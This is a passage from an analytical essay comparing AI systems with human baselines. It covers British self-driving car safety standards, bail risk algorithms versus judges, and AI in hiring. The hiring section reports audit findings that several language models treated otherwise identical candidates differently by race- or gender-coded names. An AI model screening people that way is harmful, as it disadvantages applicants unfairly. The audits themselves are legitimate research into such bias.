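average rate = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 crashes per million miles

A self-driving car with 2.7 crashes per million miles would crash 10% less often than the average driver but 35% more often than a careful one. Whether it made the roads safer would depend on whom it replaced. It would cut the crash rate of people driving home drunk by more than three quarters, but if mostly careful drivers bought it, there would be more crashes than before.

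A car with 2 crashes per million miles would meet the careful standard and be no more dangerous than either group. It could still fail the Act's second condition by adding traffic. If it replaced average driving but covered more than one and a half miles for every mile people used to drive, total crashes would rise.

### A draft without a number

Before the Act, the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland considered three standards:

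- as safe as a competent and careful driver;
- as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents through their own fault;
- safer overall than the average driver.

Everyone who replied to the commissions wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the rest. The commissions left the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed the first option, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

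The Act allows a standard higher than careful and competent, but the draft statement that the department published in June 2026 sets it at "equivalent". The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, that one would add to international requirements, and that the safety benefits would arrive later as a result. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the industry body ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). MPs debated the regulation of driverless vehicles on 25 November, and two days later *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) still described the statement as a draft. Both Houses of Parliament must approve it before the government can authorise any vehicle under the Act. The law firm CMS says in *UK Government consults on safety principles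 for automated vehicles* that the whole Act is expected to be in operation in the second half of 2027.

The draft contains no numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department doubts that small British trials will soon produce enough data to test such a target. Risk also varies by type of road, police collision records are unreliable in some areas, and crash figures are available only once the cars are on the road.

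Instead, the department wants to judge behaviour. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Two government agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess people. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for automated lane keeping, but with a higher standard, that of a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

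The weakest step in the department's reasoning is its assumption that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. A short driving test is informative about people because someone who notices a cyclist at one junction will probably notice one at the next. But software can fail in ways no examiner would think to test, and the department itself warns that self-driving cars may bring different risks, so the later checks matter a good deal. The Act requires yearly reports on the fleet's performance, which will have to use crash data.

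But there is still no crash rate for careful drivers. The department cites Waymo's American results, which use average drivers as the baseline. A large enough margin over average drivers can make up for the missing rate. Waymo's cars had about a third as many crashes per mile as human drivers in the same cities, so careful drivers would be safer only if their crash rate were less than about a third of the average. In the invented example, careful drivers crash at two thirds of the average rate.

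The margin is less certain to hold in Britain, which has fewer than half as many road deaths per mile as the United States. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) expresses doubt that results from American cities will carry over to London's complex road network. Under the draft principles, any comparison with people should use similar places and British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

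### The UN and German standards

A planned United Nations regulation on automated driving systems uses almost the same words as the British Act, requiring safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". This requirement concerns only how well the system drives, so it has no equivalent of the British condition that the roads as a whole become safer. In June 2026 the department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027, if adopted.

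In 2017, the German government's ethics commission on automated driving held that licensing is justifiable only if the systems are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a "positive balance of risks". This resembles the second British condition without the first. The car with 2.7 crashes per million miles could pass the German test if it replaced a typical mix of drivers, but it would fail the British one. The commission intended its test as a minimum, and its stated aim was to keep reducing harm until there was none.

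### The case for releasing imperfect cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND made the best-known case for a low bar in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes their model, which accounts for how widely the cars spread, how they affect demand for travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether they can be upgraded.

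RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In the first, autonomous cars go on sale in the US in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040, account for 80% of miles after 30 years, and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the short term in most of them.

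A much simpler calculation shows where the difference comes from:

lives saved in a year = deaths without the cars × their share of miles × their safety advantage

Suppose there would be 40,000 deaths a year without the cars, that their share of miles and their safety both grow in a straight line, and that each levels off once it reaches the figure in the scenario. Nearly perfect cars count as 90% safer than human drivers. These are the results up to 2070, with three variations:

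| Assumption | Lives saved by early release | Lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's two scenarios, simplified | 840,000 | 432,000 |
| Waiting delays release only to 2035 | 840,000 | 576,000 |
| After a 2040 release, cars reach 80% of miles in 10 years | 840,000 | 720,000 |
| Cars released early stay only 10% safer | 96,000 | 432,000 |

The figures in the first row are lower than RAND's, mainly because RAND assumes that travel will grow, but the proportions are similar. In the second row, the cars become nearly perfect just as quickly without being on sale, and early release still has a large advantage. Most of that advantage therefore comes from the decades drivers take to replace their cars, and less from what the cars learn on the road.

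The last row shows the most important assumption, that cars released early will greatly improve. In this calculation, early release matches waiting only if those cars become about 46% safer than human drivers by 2035. Older cars also have to receive the improvements, or their owners will keep driving the 2020 version.

The calculation also treats every mile as if an average driver would otherwise have driven it. If the first buyers were careful people in modern cars, a self-driving car 10% safer than the average driver could increase deaths for several years, until it improved.

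Kalra does not recommend releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver. A crash could cause a public backlash that stops the whole industry, so she thinks the right answer is "probably somewhere in between". On the simplified figures, early release would still save more lives on average if the chance of a backlash was below about 49%, assuming that a backlash would mean the cars saved no lives and that waiting carried no such risk. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving company, and says he had no influence on the work.

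This is a strong argument against demanding near perfection, but a weaker one against the British standard of a careful and competent driver, which is far below perfection. Companies can also improve their software with small fleets before selling to everyone, as Waymo did. The argument would count against the British standard if meeting it took many more years than beating the average driver. The department uses the same reasoning to reject any higher standard.

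### How safe people want the cars to be

Many people want much more than a 10% improvement. In a 2019 study, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether different levels of traffic risk were acceptable, some for self-driving cars and others for human-driven ones. By comparing the levels of risk that equal shares of people accepted, they found that self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the present one.

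Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found similarly high demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. They attribute these demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who thinks she is an excellent driver will expect a car that is slightly better than the average driver to drive worse than she does.

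She may well be right. In the example above, the careful drivers who cover 90% of the miles are safer than the average, because a small group of dangerous drivers raises the average risk. The careful drivers have good reason to reject a car that only just beats the average. But this would justify asking for a car one and a half times as safe as the average driver, not five times.

Another reason to ask for more is that pedestrians never agreed to share the street with a company's software. A driver may also accept a risk she controls more readily than one she doesn't. Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of self-driving cars, argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a net reduction in harm is only a starting point. Total harm could fall, for example, while harm to cyclists rose. To prevent this, the British draft requires that no group of road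 users face a disproportionate increase in risk.

Still, a survey answer is a poor basis for a legal minimum. Respondents can ask for a car five times as safe without giving anything up, and the question usually leaves out the people who will die on the roads while everyone waits for it. Opinions also depend on how researchers explain the choice. In workshops for the department, people were more willing to accept the careful and competent standard once they understood that it was higher than average. A safety standard also won't prevent job losses, which are what British people fear most about driverless cars, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026).

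The surveys can help to predict a backlash. The research group DG Cities found that making self-driving cars safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. It also found that describing the cars' own safety features persuaded people better than pointing out how badly humans drive, as the Awful Human Argument does.

### Human driving as a low bar

Some critics think even careful drivers are the wrong baseline. The Department for Transport's summary of 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence includes complaints that any comparison with human drivers risks setting an unambitious standard. Several respondents pointed to trains and aircraft, where the public expects the whole system to prevent accidents.

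Governments can also make human driving less deadly without self-driving cars. *The Road to Zero* (Ecola, Popper and colleagues, 2018) describes the "Safe System" approach of designing roads and vehicles so that drivers' inevitable mistakes don't kill. Preliminary estimates put American road deaths in 2025 at their lowest since 2019, which the National Safety Council credits partly to safer road design and changes in policy. Governments could do much more. In the National Academies' *Strengthening Safety on U.S. Roadways*, the researcher Schofer says of American practice that there is "good information out there that we're not using".

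This means that a car that passes the test today can fail it later. The British government wants to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65% by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. Suppose it succeeds by improving human driving alone, and people travel as much as before. A self-driving car that causes half as many of these casualties per mile as drivers did in 2024 would then cause about 40% more per mile than drivers in 2035.

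However, some measures that help human drivers would also help the self-driving car. A safer junction or a crash barrier protects passengers in both kinds of car, so the self-driving car might keep much of its safety advantage. Stricter enforcement against drink-driving would improve only the human record. The Act's second condition can account for either case, because it compares road safety with how safe the roads would "otherwise be", which includes any improvements that happen anyway.

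The condition doesn't cover improvements that the government could make but won't. That is reasonable when deciding whether to authorise a company's car, because refusing authorisation would not improve the roads. Better roads and better cars compete mainly for public money, street space or passengers. A robotaxi may be safer than every private car in London and still make travel more dangerous if it draws people off the buses. Companies need Transport for London's consent, as well as a government permit, to carry passengers there. Transport for London can consider the effect on bus use when they apply, and it may take the mayor's wider transport plans into account.

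## Bail algorithms compared with judges

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides within a day or two whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, or demand cash bail, money that the court keeps if the defendant doesn't come back. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail and may lose a job or a home, although no court has convicted them.

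A judge deciding bail can err by releasing someone who then misses court or commits a crime, or by jailing someone who would have done neither. An algorithm can estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a crime if released, but it can't determine how much risk justifies jail. Bail still suits a comparison between judges and algorithms better than sentencing does, because the decision depends mostly on a prediction about the next few months.

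Most of the algorithms in use are simple. *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), found that most risk tools use traditional statistical formulas and hardly any use machine learning. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, adds up points for nine factors, mainly the defendant's age and criminal history. Researchers can test such a tool on pairs of defendants, one who got into trouble and one who didn't, by checking how often it rated the first as higher risk. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools that found figures from 64% to 73%. The tools therefore predict better than guessing, but judges may predict just as well.

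### Missing outcomes in New York

The best-known comparison with judges, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released nearly three quarters of them, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a machine-learning algorithm to predict, from a defendant's age, current charges and criminal record, whether they would miss court, and then tested it on cases not used in training.

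Some of the judges' decisions look hard to defend. The judges released almost half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court.

To show that the algorithm would decide better overall, though, the researchers had to know what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. They couldn't observe this, because a defendant in jail has no opportunity to miss a court date. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the human decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe.

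Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants, releases 700 and jails 300. Of the 700, 105 miss court. An algorithm would jail 100 people whom the judge released, and would release 100 whom the judge jailed. Court records show that 40 of the people it would jail missed court, so jailing them would have prevented 40 failures. But there are no records of what the people it would release would have done:

- If 10 of them had missed court, the total would fall from 105 to 75, a clear win for the algorithm.
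- If 50 of them had missed court, perhaps because the judge noticed something alarming that isn't in the file, the total would rise to 115.

The judge's records are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the algorithm is better.

To estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, Kleinberg and colleagues first assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. On that assumption, an algorithm that jailed as many people as the judges did would have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7%. One that kept missed court dates at the same level would have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people. The often-quoted 25% fall in crime is a fall in missed court dates, because the paper uses "crime" for whatever the judge is trying to prevent, and New York law required judges to consider only the risk of missing court.

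### Lenient and strict judges

A safer comparison uses the differences between judges. Some judges release many more defendants than others, and cases are assigned roughly at random among judges in the same courthouse at the same time, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 120 miss court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 95 miss court. By jailing 100 more people, the strict judge has prevented 25 missed court dates. The algorithm instead starts with the 800 people the lenient judge released and jails the 100 with the highest predicted risk. Their outcomes are known because the lenient judge released them all. If 50 of them missed court, the algorithm would have prevented twice as many missed court dates as the strict judge while jailing the same number of additional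 people.

The real data showed a similar pattern. The algorithm would have needed to jail only about half as many extra people as the stricter judges did to achieve the same reduction in missed court dates. This is good evidence that stricter judges choose the extra people they jail from across the whole range of risk, rather than jailing the next-riskiest defendants.

The method assumes that lenient and strict judges are equally good at noticing things outside the file. It can test whether the algorithm would make better choices about whom to jail among the people a judge released, but not whether it could safely release people whom every judge jails. The 42% reduction in jailing therefore depends more on the filled-in outcomes than the criticism of the strict judges does.

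### Goals that the algorithm leaves out

A judge who jails someone with a low risk of missing court may not have made a mistake. The judge may be worried about violence, racial disparities, or the defendant's children, while the algorithm predicts only missed court dates. An algorithm will tend to seem better than people when both are scored only on the outcome it predicts.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested several versions of this concern. They checked whether the algorithm's choices would have led to more crime of other kinds, and found reductions in every category, including violent crime. They also found that the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

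"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" also tested a second algorithm, which was trained to predict the judges' own decisions from the facts on file. This algorithm outperformed the judges. It should have done worse if the judges had good reasons, not recorded in the file, for departing from their usual pattern. Similarly, Goldberg found that equations based on clinicians' ratings were more accurate than the clinicians.

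These tests work only for goals that leave some trace in the data. For example, the court's records have no column showing that a judge released a mother to keep her children out of care.

Ashesh Rambachan, an economist, later asked whether any consistent set of goals, combined with any private information, could explain each New York judge's decisions. Suppose a judge releases one type of defendant and jails another, and the released type misses court more often than the jailed type possibly could have. No goal can explain those decisions unless the judge cares about the difference between the types for its own sake. Courthouse News reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of the judges make such systematic prediction mistakes. The real share could be much higher, but for as many as 80% of the judges, the data can't rule out good reasons. I think the fairest reading of the New York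 evidence is that judges make real mistakes, but that these don't account for all of the algorithm's simulated advantage.

### Untrained people and the COMPAS tool

The New York studies used real judges as the human baseline. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) used a much easier baseline, 400 people paid through a website for odd jobs. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

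Dressel and Farid compared the participants' predictions with those of COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes the main version of COMPAS, which turns the answers to 137 questions into risk scores from 1 to 10. The untrained participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. When Dressel and Farid pooled the participants' predictions by majority vote, the majority answer was right 67% of the time. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

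This result weakens the case for a tool with 137 questions, but it doesn't show that judges are as accurate as COMPAS, because no judges took part. Dressel and Farid also told participants after each answer whether it was right, feedback that judges lack.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But algorithms outperformed people when the researchers removed the immediate feedback, which made people do worse, and when the descriptions contained more risk factors, as a real case file would.

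The gap was especially wide for violent crime, where participants without feedback were right about 60% of the time and COMPAS was right 89% of the time. But only 11% of the defendants in that data were rearrested for a violent crime, so predicting that nobody would be rearrested for one would also have been right 89% of the time. The participants erred mainly by predicting far too much violence. Feedback let them learn that it was rare. Judges seldom get such prompt feedback, and never get it for defendants in jail, so the conditions without feedback are closer to a courtroom.

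Dressel and Lin drew different lessons from the two experiments. In Yale Scientific, Dressel called accuracy below 70% "really low" given what is at stake, and cited a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Lin replied that people are biased too, and that even an imperfect algorithm could make decisions more consistent. Both can be right, because Dressel's point is a reason to be careful about jailing anyone on a prediction, whether a person or an algorithm makes it, and Lin's is about which of two poor predictors to use.

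### What judges did with the scores

In practice, courts give the algorithm's estimate to a judge, who can ignore it. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points over the following months, but that more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," said Megan Stevenson, the law professor who studied the change.

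Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017) found that Kentucky's use of a risk assessment tool only slightly increased the number of people released before trial, while missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The New York simulation had predicted far less jailing without these increases. Kentucky used a simpler tool, so this isn't a direct test of the New York algorithm, but it shows how much a simulation leaves out when it assumes that judges will follow the algorithm's recommendations.

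Judges might override a recommendation because they know something important or because they are mistaken. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) separates the two by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. According to the NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, and 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made good use of facts that the algorithm lacked. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had distinguished good overrides from bad ones. This one suggests that a few judges can recognize exceptions that justify an override, but that most who think they have found one are wrong.

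Recommendations can also change a judge's incentives. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50%. Albright thinks this is because judges can point to the algorithm if someone they release commits a violent crime. If so, an algorithm could reduce jailing without giving judges any new information about risk. Interviews with judges in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) likewise suggest that they use the scores selectively, when the scores support the decision they want to make.

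### The Dane County trial

The strongest evidence on actual use comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At each hearing, a judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond (release on a signed promise to return). The researchers randomly selected the cases in which the judge saw the PSA's recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), an early analysis of the trial, found that the recommendations had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, with some signs that they made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the PSA rated as risky.

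Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used 1,891 first arrests from the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone. Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how defendants who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, but randomisation provides a way around this problem.

Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without recommendations, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who then stay out of trouble. With recommendations, the number is 620. The groups are alike apart from chance, so each has about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if given a signature bond. If 20 more of these people got signature bonds, 20 fewer got unnecessary cash bail. The researchers can therefore measure the change in these mistakes without knowing how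 many there were in either group.

In the real trial, recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) changed some of the judge's decisions but didn't make them significantly more accurate. The judge disagreed with the PSA in 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 24% after seeing it, and imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases either way.

The PSA never decided a case alone in the trial, so its performance without a judge is harder to estimate. The records show what happened when the PSA recommended bail but the judge granted a signature bond. When the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge imposed bail, there is no record of what would have happened under the signature bond, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate the best and worst possible results. Even so, the PSA alone would clearly have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge, and its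 overall error rate for new violent crime was also significantly higher.

This is compatible with the finding that 90% of judges do worse than an algorithm, because the two studies measure different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate, so they tested which was better at identifying risky defendants. In Dane County, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, far more often than the judge imposed it, and that alone can produce a higher error rate.

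Violent crime shows how. About 5% of the defendants were arrested for a new violent crime. Suppose that the same 5% would have been violent if the judge had given everyone a signature bond. Then

PSA, if it caught every violent defendant: 36.5% − 5% = 31.5% wrong

judge, after missing every violent defendant: 25.2% + 5% = 30.2% wrong

The PSA would have a higher error rate than the judge even if it predicted violence perfectly and the judge couldn't predict it at all. Giving everyone a signature bond would be wrong only 5% of the time, less often than either. This calculation, like the error rates above, treats demanding bail unnecessarily as being just as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. Few people would accept that, and the researchers' method can weight the two errors differently.

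The trial is therefore good evidence against letting the PSA's recommendations decide bail in Dane County, since a county that adopts them also adopts their threshold for bail. It is weak evidence that the judge predicts better than the PSA. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method because the data are interim. They also found that a large language model would have done worse than the judge, but they used a model available by October 2024, and models have improved a lot since then.

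Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that algorithms have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far. They treat a tool's accuracy, its performance against judges and its effect on judges as separate questions, and a tool that does well on one may not do well on the others.

### The case against predicting

Some critics think better algorithms would not solve the problem. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the practice of using machine learning to predict individuals' futures and making decisions about them based on those predictions. After reviewing 387 reports, articles and other texts, they argue that such systems share flaws that are hard to fix technically and that cancel out the promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. They would presume any such system illegitimate unless its developer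 can show how it avoids these flaws.

Bail algorithms have several of these flaws. They are meant to predict crime but are trained on arrests, which also depend on where police patrol. A tool trained on past defendants may fail when the law or the population changes. Defendants may have no practical way to contest a score.

The most important flaw is that a court can't decide what to do from a prediction alone. Defendants may be likely to miss court because they plan to leave the country, or because they have a bad memory and rely on an unreliable bus. Jail prevents the missed date in either case, but a text message might be enough for the forgetful defendant. Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) found that text reminders reduced missed court dates for minor offences in New York by about a fifth. That is close to the gain in the bail simulation, although for less serious cases,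 and it doesn't require a risk score or jailing more people. The comparison should include reminders as part of the best achievable alternative without AI.

Defenders of the algorithms can reply that judges have most of the same flaws, since they also learn from arrests and predict without knowing what would help. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the New York study, describe a justice system full of the inconsistency that Sunstein calls noise. If algorithms are presumed illegitimate until proven otherwise, judges' current errors will continue to keep people in jail in the meantime.

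This reply is a good argument against a permanent ban, but not against putting the burden of proof on developers. Kentucky and Dane County show that a tool can look good in historical data and achieve little in court, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence of how a tool performs in use. The two camps have also moved closer together. All four critics of predictive optimisation and two of the Dane County researchers co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). They argue that putting a prediction system into use is a change of policy, so researchers should study its effects as they would those of any other policy.

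### A double standard of explanation

Critics also complain that nobody can see why a complex algorithm rates one defendant as riskier than another. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect a double standard in demanding more transparency from algorithms than from judges. People often don't know the real causes of their own decisions, and the reasons they give may be made up afterwards.

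Scott Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people, and the second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to complain that they should be more transparent. Hill objects to the second premise because AI systems may be no more opaque than people, but they are opaque in a very different way. We have long experience of how people go wrong, so a lawyer knows to watch for a tired or prejudiced judge, but nobody has comparable experience of a new algorithm's mistakes. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a double standard, and describes two kinds of situation that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

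Another reason to ask more of an algorithm than of a judge is that a flaw in a widely used tool affects defendants across the country, while one judge's hidden prejudice affects only the defendants in one courtroom. A judge's stated reasons are also useful, even if they aren't the true causes of the decision. If a judge says that the defendant has missed court three times, the defence lawyer can check this and correct it if it was only once.

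For bail, however, courts rarely have to choose between an opaque judge and an opaque machine. A lawyer can work out a PSA score by hand, which nobody can do with a judge's intuition. The algorithm in the New York simulation combined many small decision trees, so it is hard to inspect, and a court would have to weigh that against its accuracy. COMPAS is hard to inspect mainly because its owner discloses little about how it works. The opacity of judges doesn't excuse this, because the company could publish its formula, whereas judges can't publish how their minds work. Courts would also lose little accuracy by insisting on a formula they can read, since one with only two factors did about as well as COMPAS.

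## Hiring by AI compared with biased recruiters

An employer almost never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job, so nobody can count a recruiter's wrong rejections. This is the selective labels problem again. Researchers therefore measure bias with made-up applicants. If two groups of these applicants are equally qualified and differ only in their names, employers who respond more often to one group must be reacting to the names.

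### Fictitious applicants

Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 such applications to 108 of the largest American companies. They sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county. They sent most vacancies four pairs of applications, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name in each pair. They assigned schools, previous jobs and other details at random, so the two groups were alike on average, although no two CVs were the same. They counted how many applicants the employer tried to reach by phone, email or text within 30 days.

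The large companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, so applicants with white names were about 9% more likely to be contacted. Kline and colleagues cite a review of recent American experiments in which white names typically got 36% more contacts, so these companies are a harder baseline for AI to beat than the usual employer.

The gap also varied widely between companies. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the researchers identified 23 companies that very probably discriminated against them. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

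This method measures a company's existing hiring process as a whole, since the first response may come from a recruiter, software or both. It measures unequal treatment well, but it can't show whether an employer picks good people, because a recruiter who chose applicants at random would pass the test.

### The same test for language models

Researchers can run the same experiment on a language model by asking it to play the recruiter. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

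The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, preferred white names. It accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Gao and colleagues describe this as larger than the human gap, for which they give an adjusted figure of 1.6 points. Compared with the main figure that Kline and colleagues report, it is the same size. None of the newer models significantly favoured white names, and most favoured Black names. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points:

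| Who did the screening | Advantage of white names | Advantage of men |
|---|---|---|
| 108 large employers | 2.1 | none on average |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | not significant | −5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | not significant | not significant |

By this measure, GPT-5.4-mini is less biased than the human baseline. But Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, favoured Black names by 3.0 points, further from equal treatment than the employers were. The gap also doesn't count errors that cancel out. Changing the name changed Llama's decision in 15% of pairs, sometimes in favour of the Black name and sometimes against it.

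Other audits differ on the direction of the bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a large 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which several models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men with comparable qualifications. It also cites two Indian audits from 2025. Zaveri and Shah found that models shortlisted more candidates with names from dominant castes, while Rao and colleagues found that changing the names in interview transcripts had no significant effect. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) finds a widespread preference for women, but it also discusses evidence that ChatGPT reproduces the gendered language of job advertisements when it judges candidates.

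Some of this disagreement probably comes from the different models and tasks. A model that scores a CV out of 100 may behave differently from one that must give a yes or no answer. When a model compares two candidates, their order can also affect the result. *Can AI Judge You?*, a 2026 audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, found that ties and order preferences were about as large as the demographic effects it was meant to measure.

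An employer therefore can't rely on a general finding about language models and needs an audit of the model it uses, with its own instructions and job advertisements. Even the audit by Gao and colleagues, the closest match to the human experiment, gave the models only the company, job title, place and date of each posting and had them judge candidates one at a time, whereas commercial screening software often ranks many candidates against a full job description.

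### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied real applicants to find out whether AI helps to choose good workers. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a company that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European firms. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 of them were eligible. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. The other 13,396 could choose either kind of interview.

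The AI agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI. It covered the same topics as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test before deciding whether to offer a job. The experiment therefore compares interviewers, since human recruiters made the final decision in both groups.

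Most of the company's recruiters expected the AI's interviews to be worse, but they led to more hires:

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

The extra offers alone would prove little, because recruiters might have lowered their standards. The last two rows are better evidence. If the AI had helped weak candidates get offers, more of them should have dropped out, but about 82% of the people who started the job were still there after a month in both groups. AI interviews therefore led to more workers who stayed, because more people started the job and about the same share remained. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 version adds that the productivity of the people hired did not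 fall.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been thoroughness. Half of its interviews covered at least ten of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. It achieved this even though 7% of its interviews had technical failures and applicants in another 5% refused to continue with an AI. Consistency also helped Meehl's formulas beat experts.

But the experiment also separated interviewing from judging. Recruiters who interviewed an applicant also judged that applicant, while recruiters in the AI group judged interviews they had not conducted. Part of the improvement might come from this separation, which a company could achieve without AI by having one recruiter interview and another decide. Adding a group that worked this way would have compared AI with the best achievable alternative without it.

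The human baseline is otherwise strong, because it consists of professional recruiters doing their normal work with a structured guide. The results probably apply best to similar jobs. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice AI currently suits structured roles with many applicants. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at PSG.

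The experiment provides much less evidence about fairness. In a survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a person. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and the 6.0% figure comes from just 22 people. Applicants can also suffer discrimination without noticing it, or suspect it where there was none. Offer rates for men and women would be more informative, but the main text doesn't include them or compare offers for any other groups.

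Only one of these experiments provides good evidence about the quality of hires, and it hardly measures fairness. The experiments that provide good evidence about fairness can't measure the quality of hires. Studies rarely measure both. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) examined 40 works on AI recruitment and found none that evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

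### Fewer errors, all on the same people

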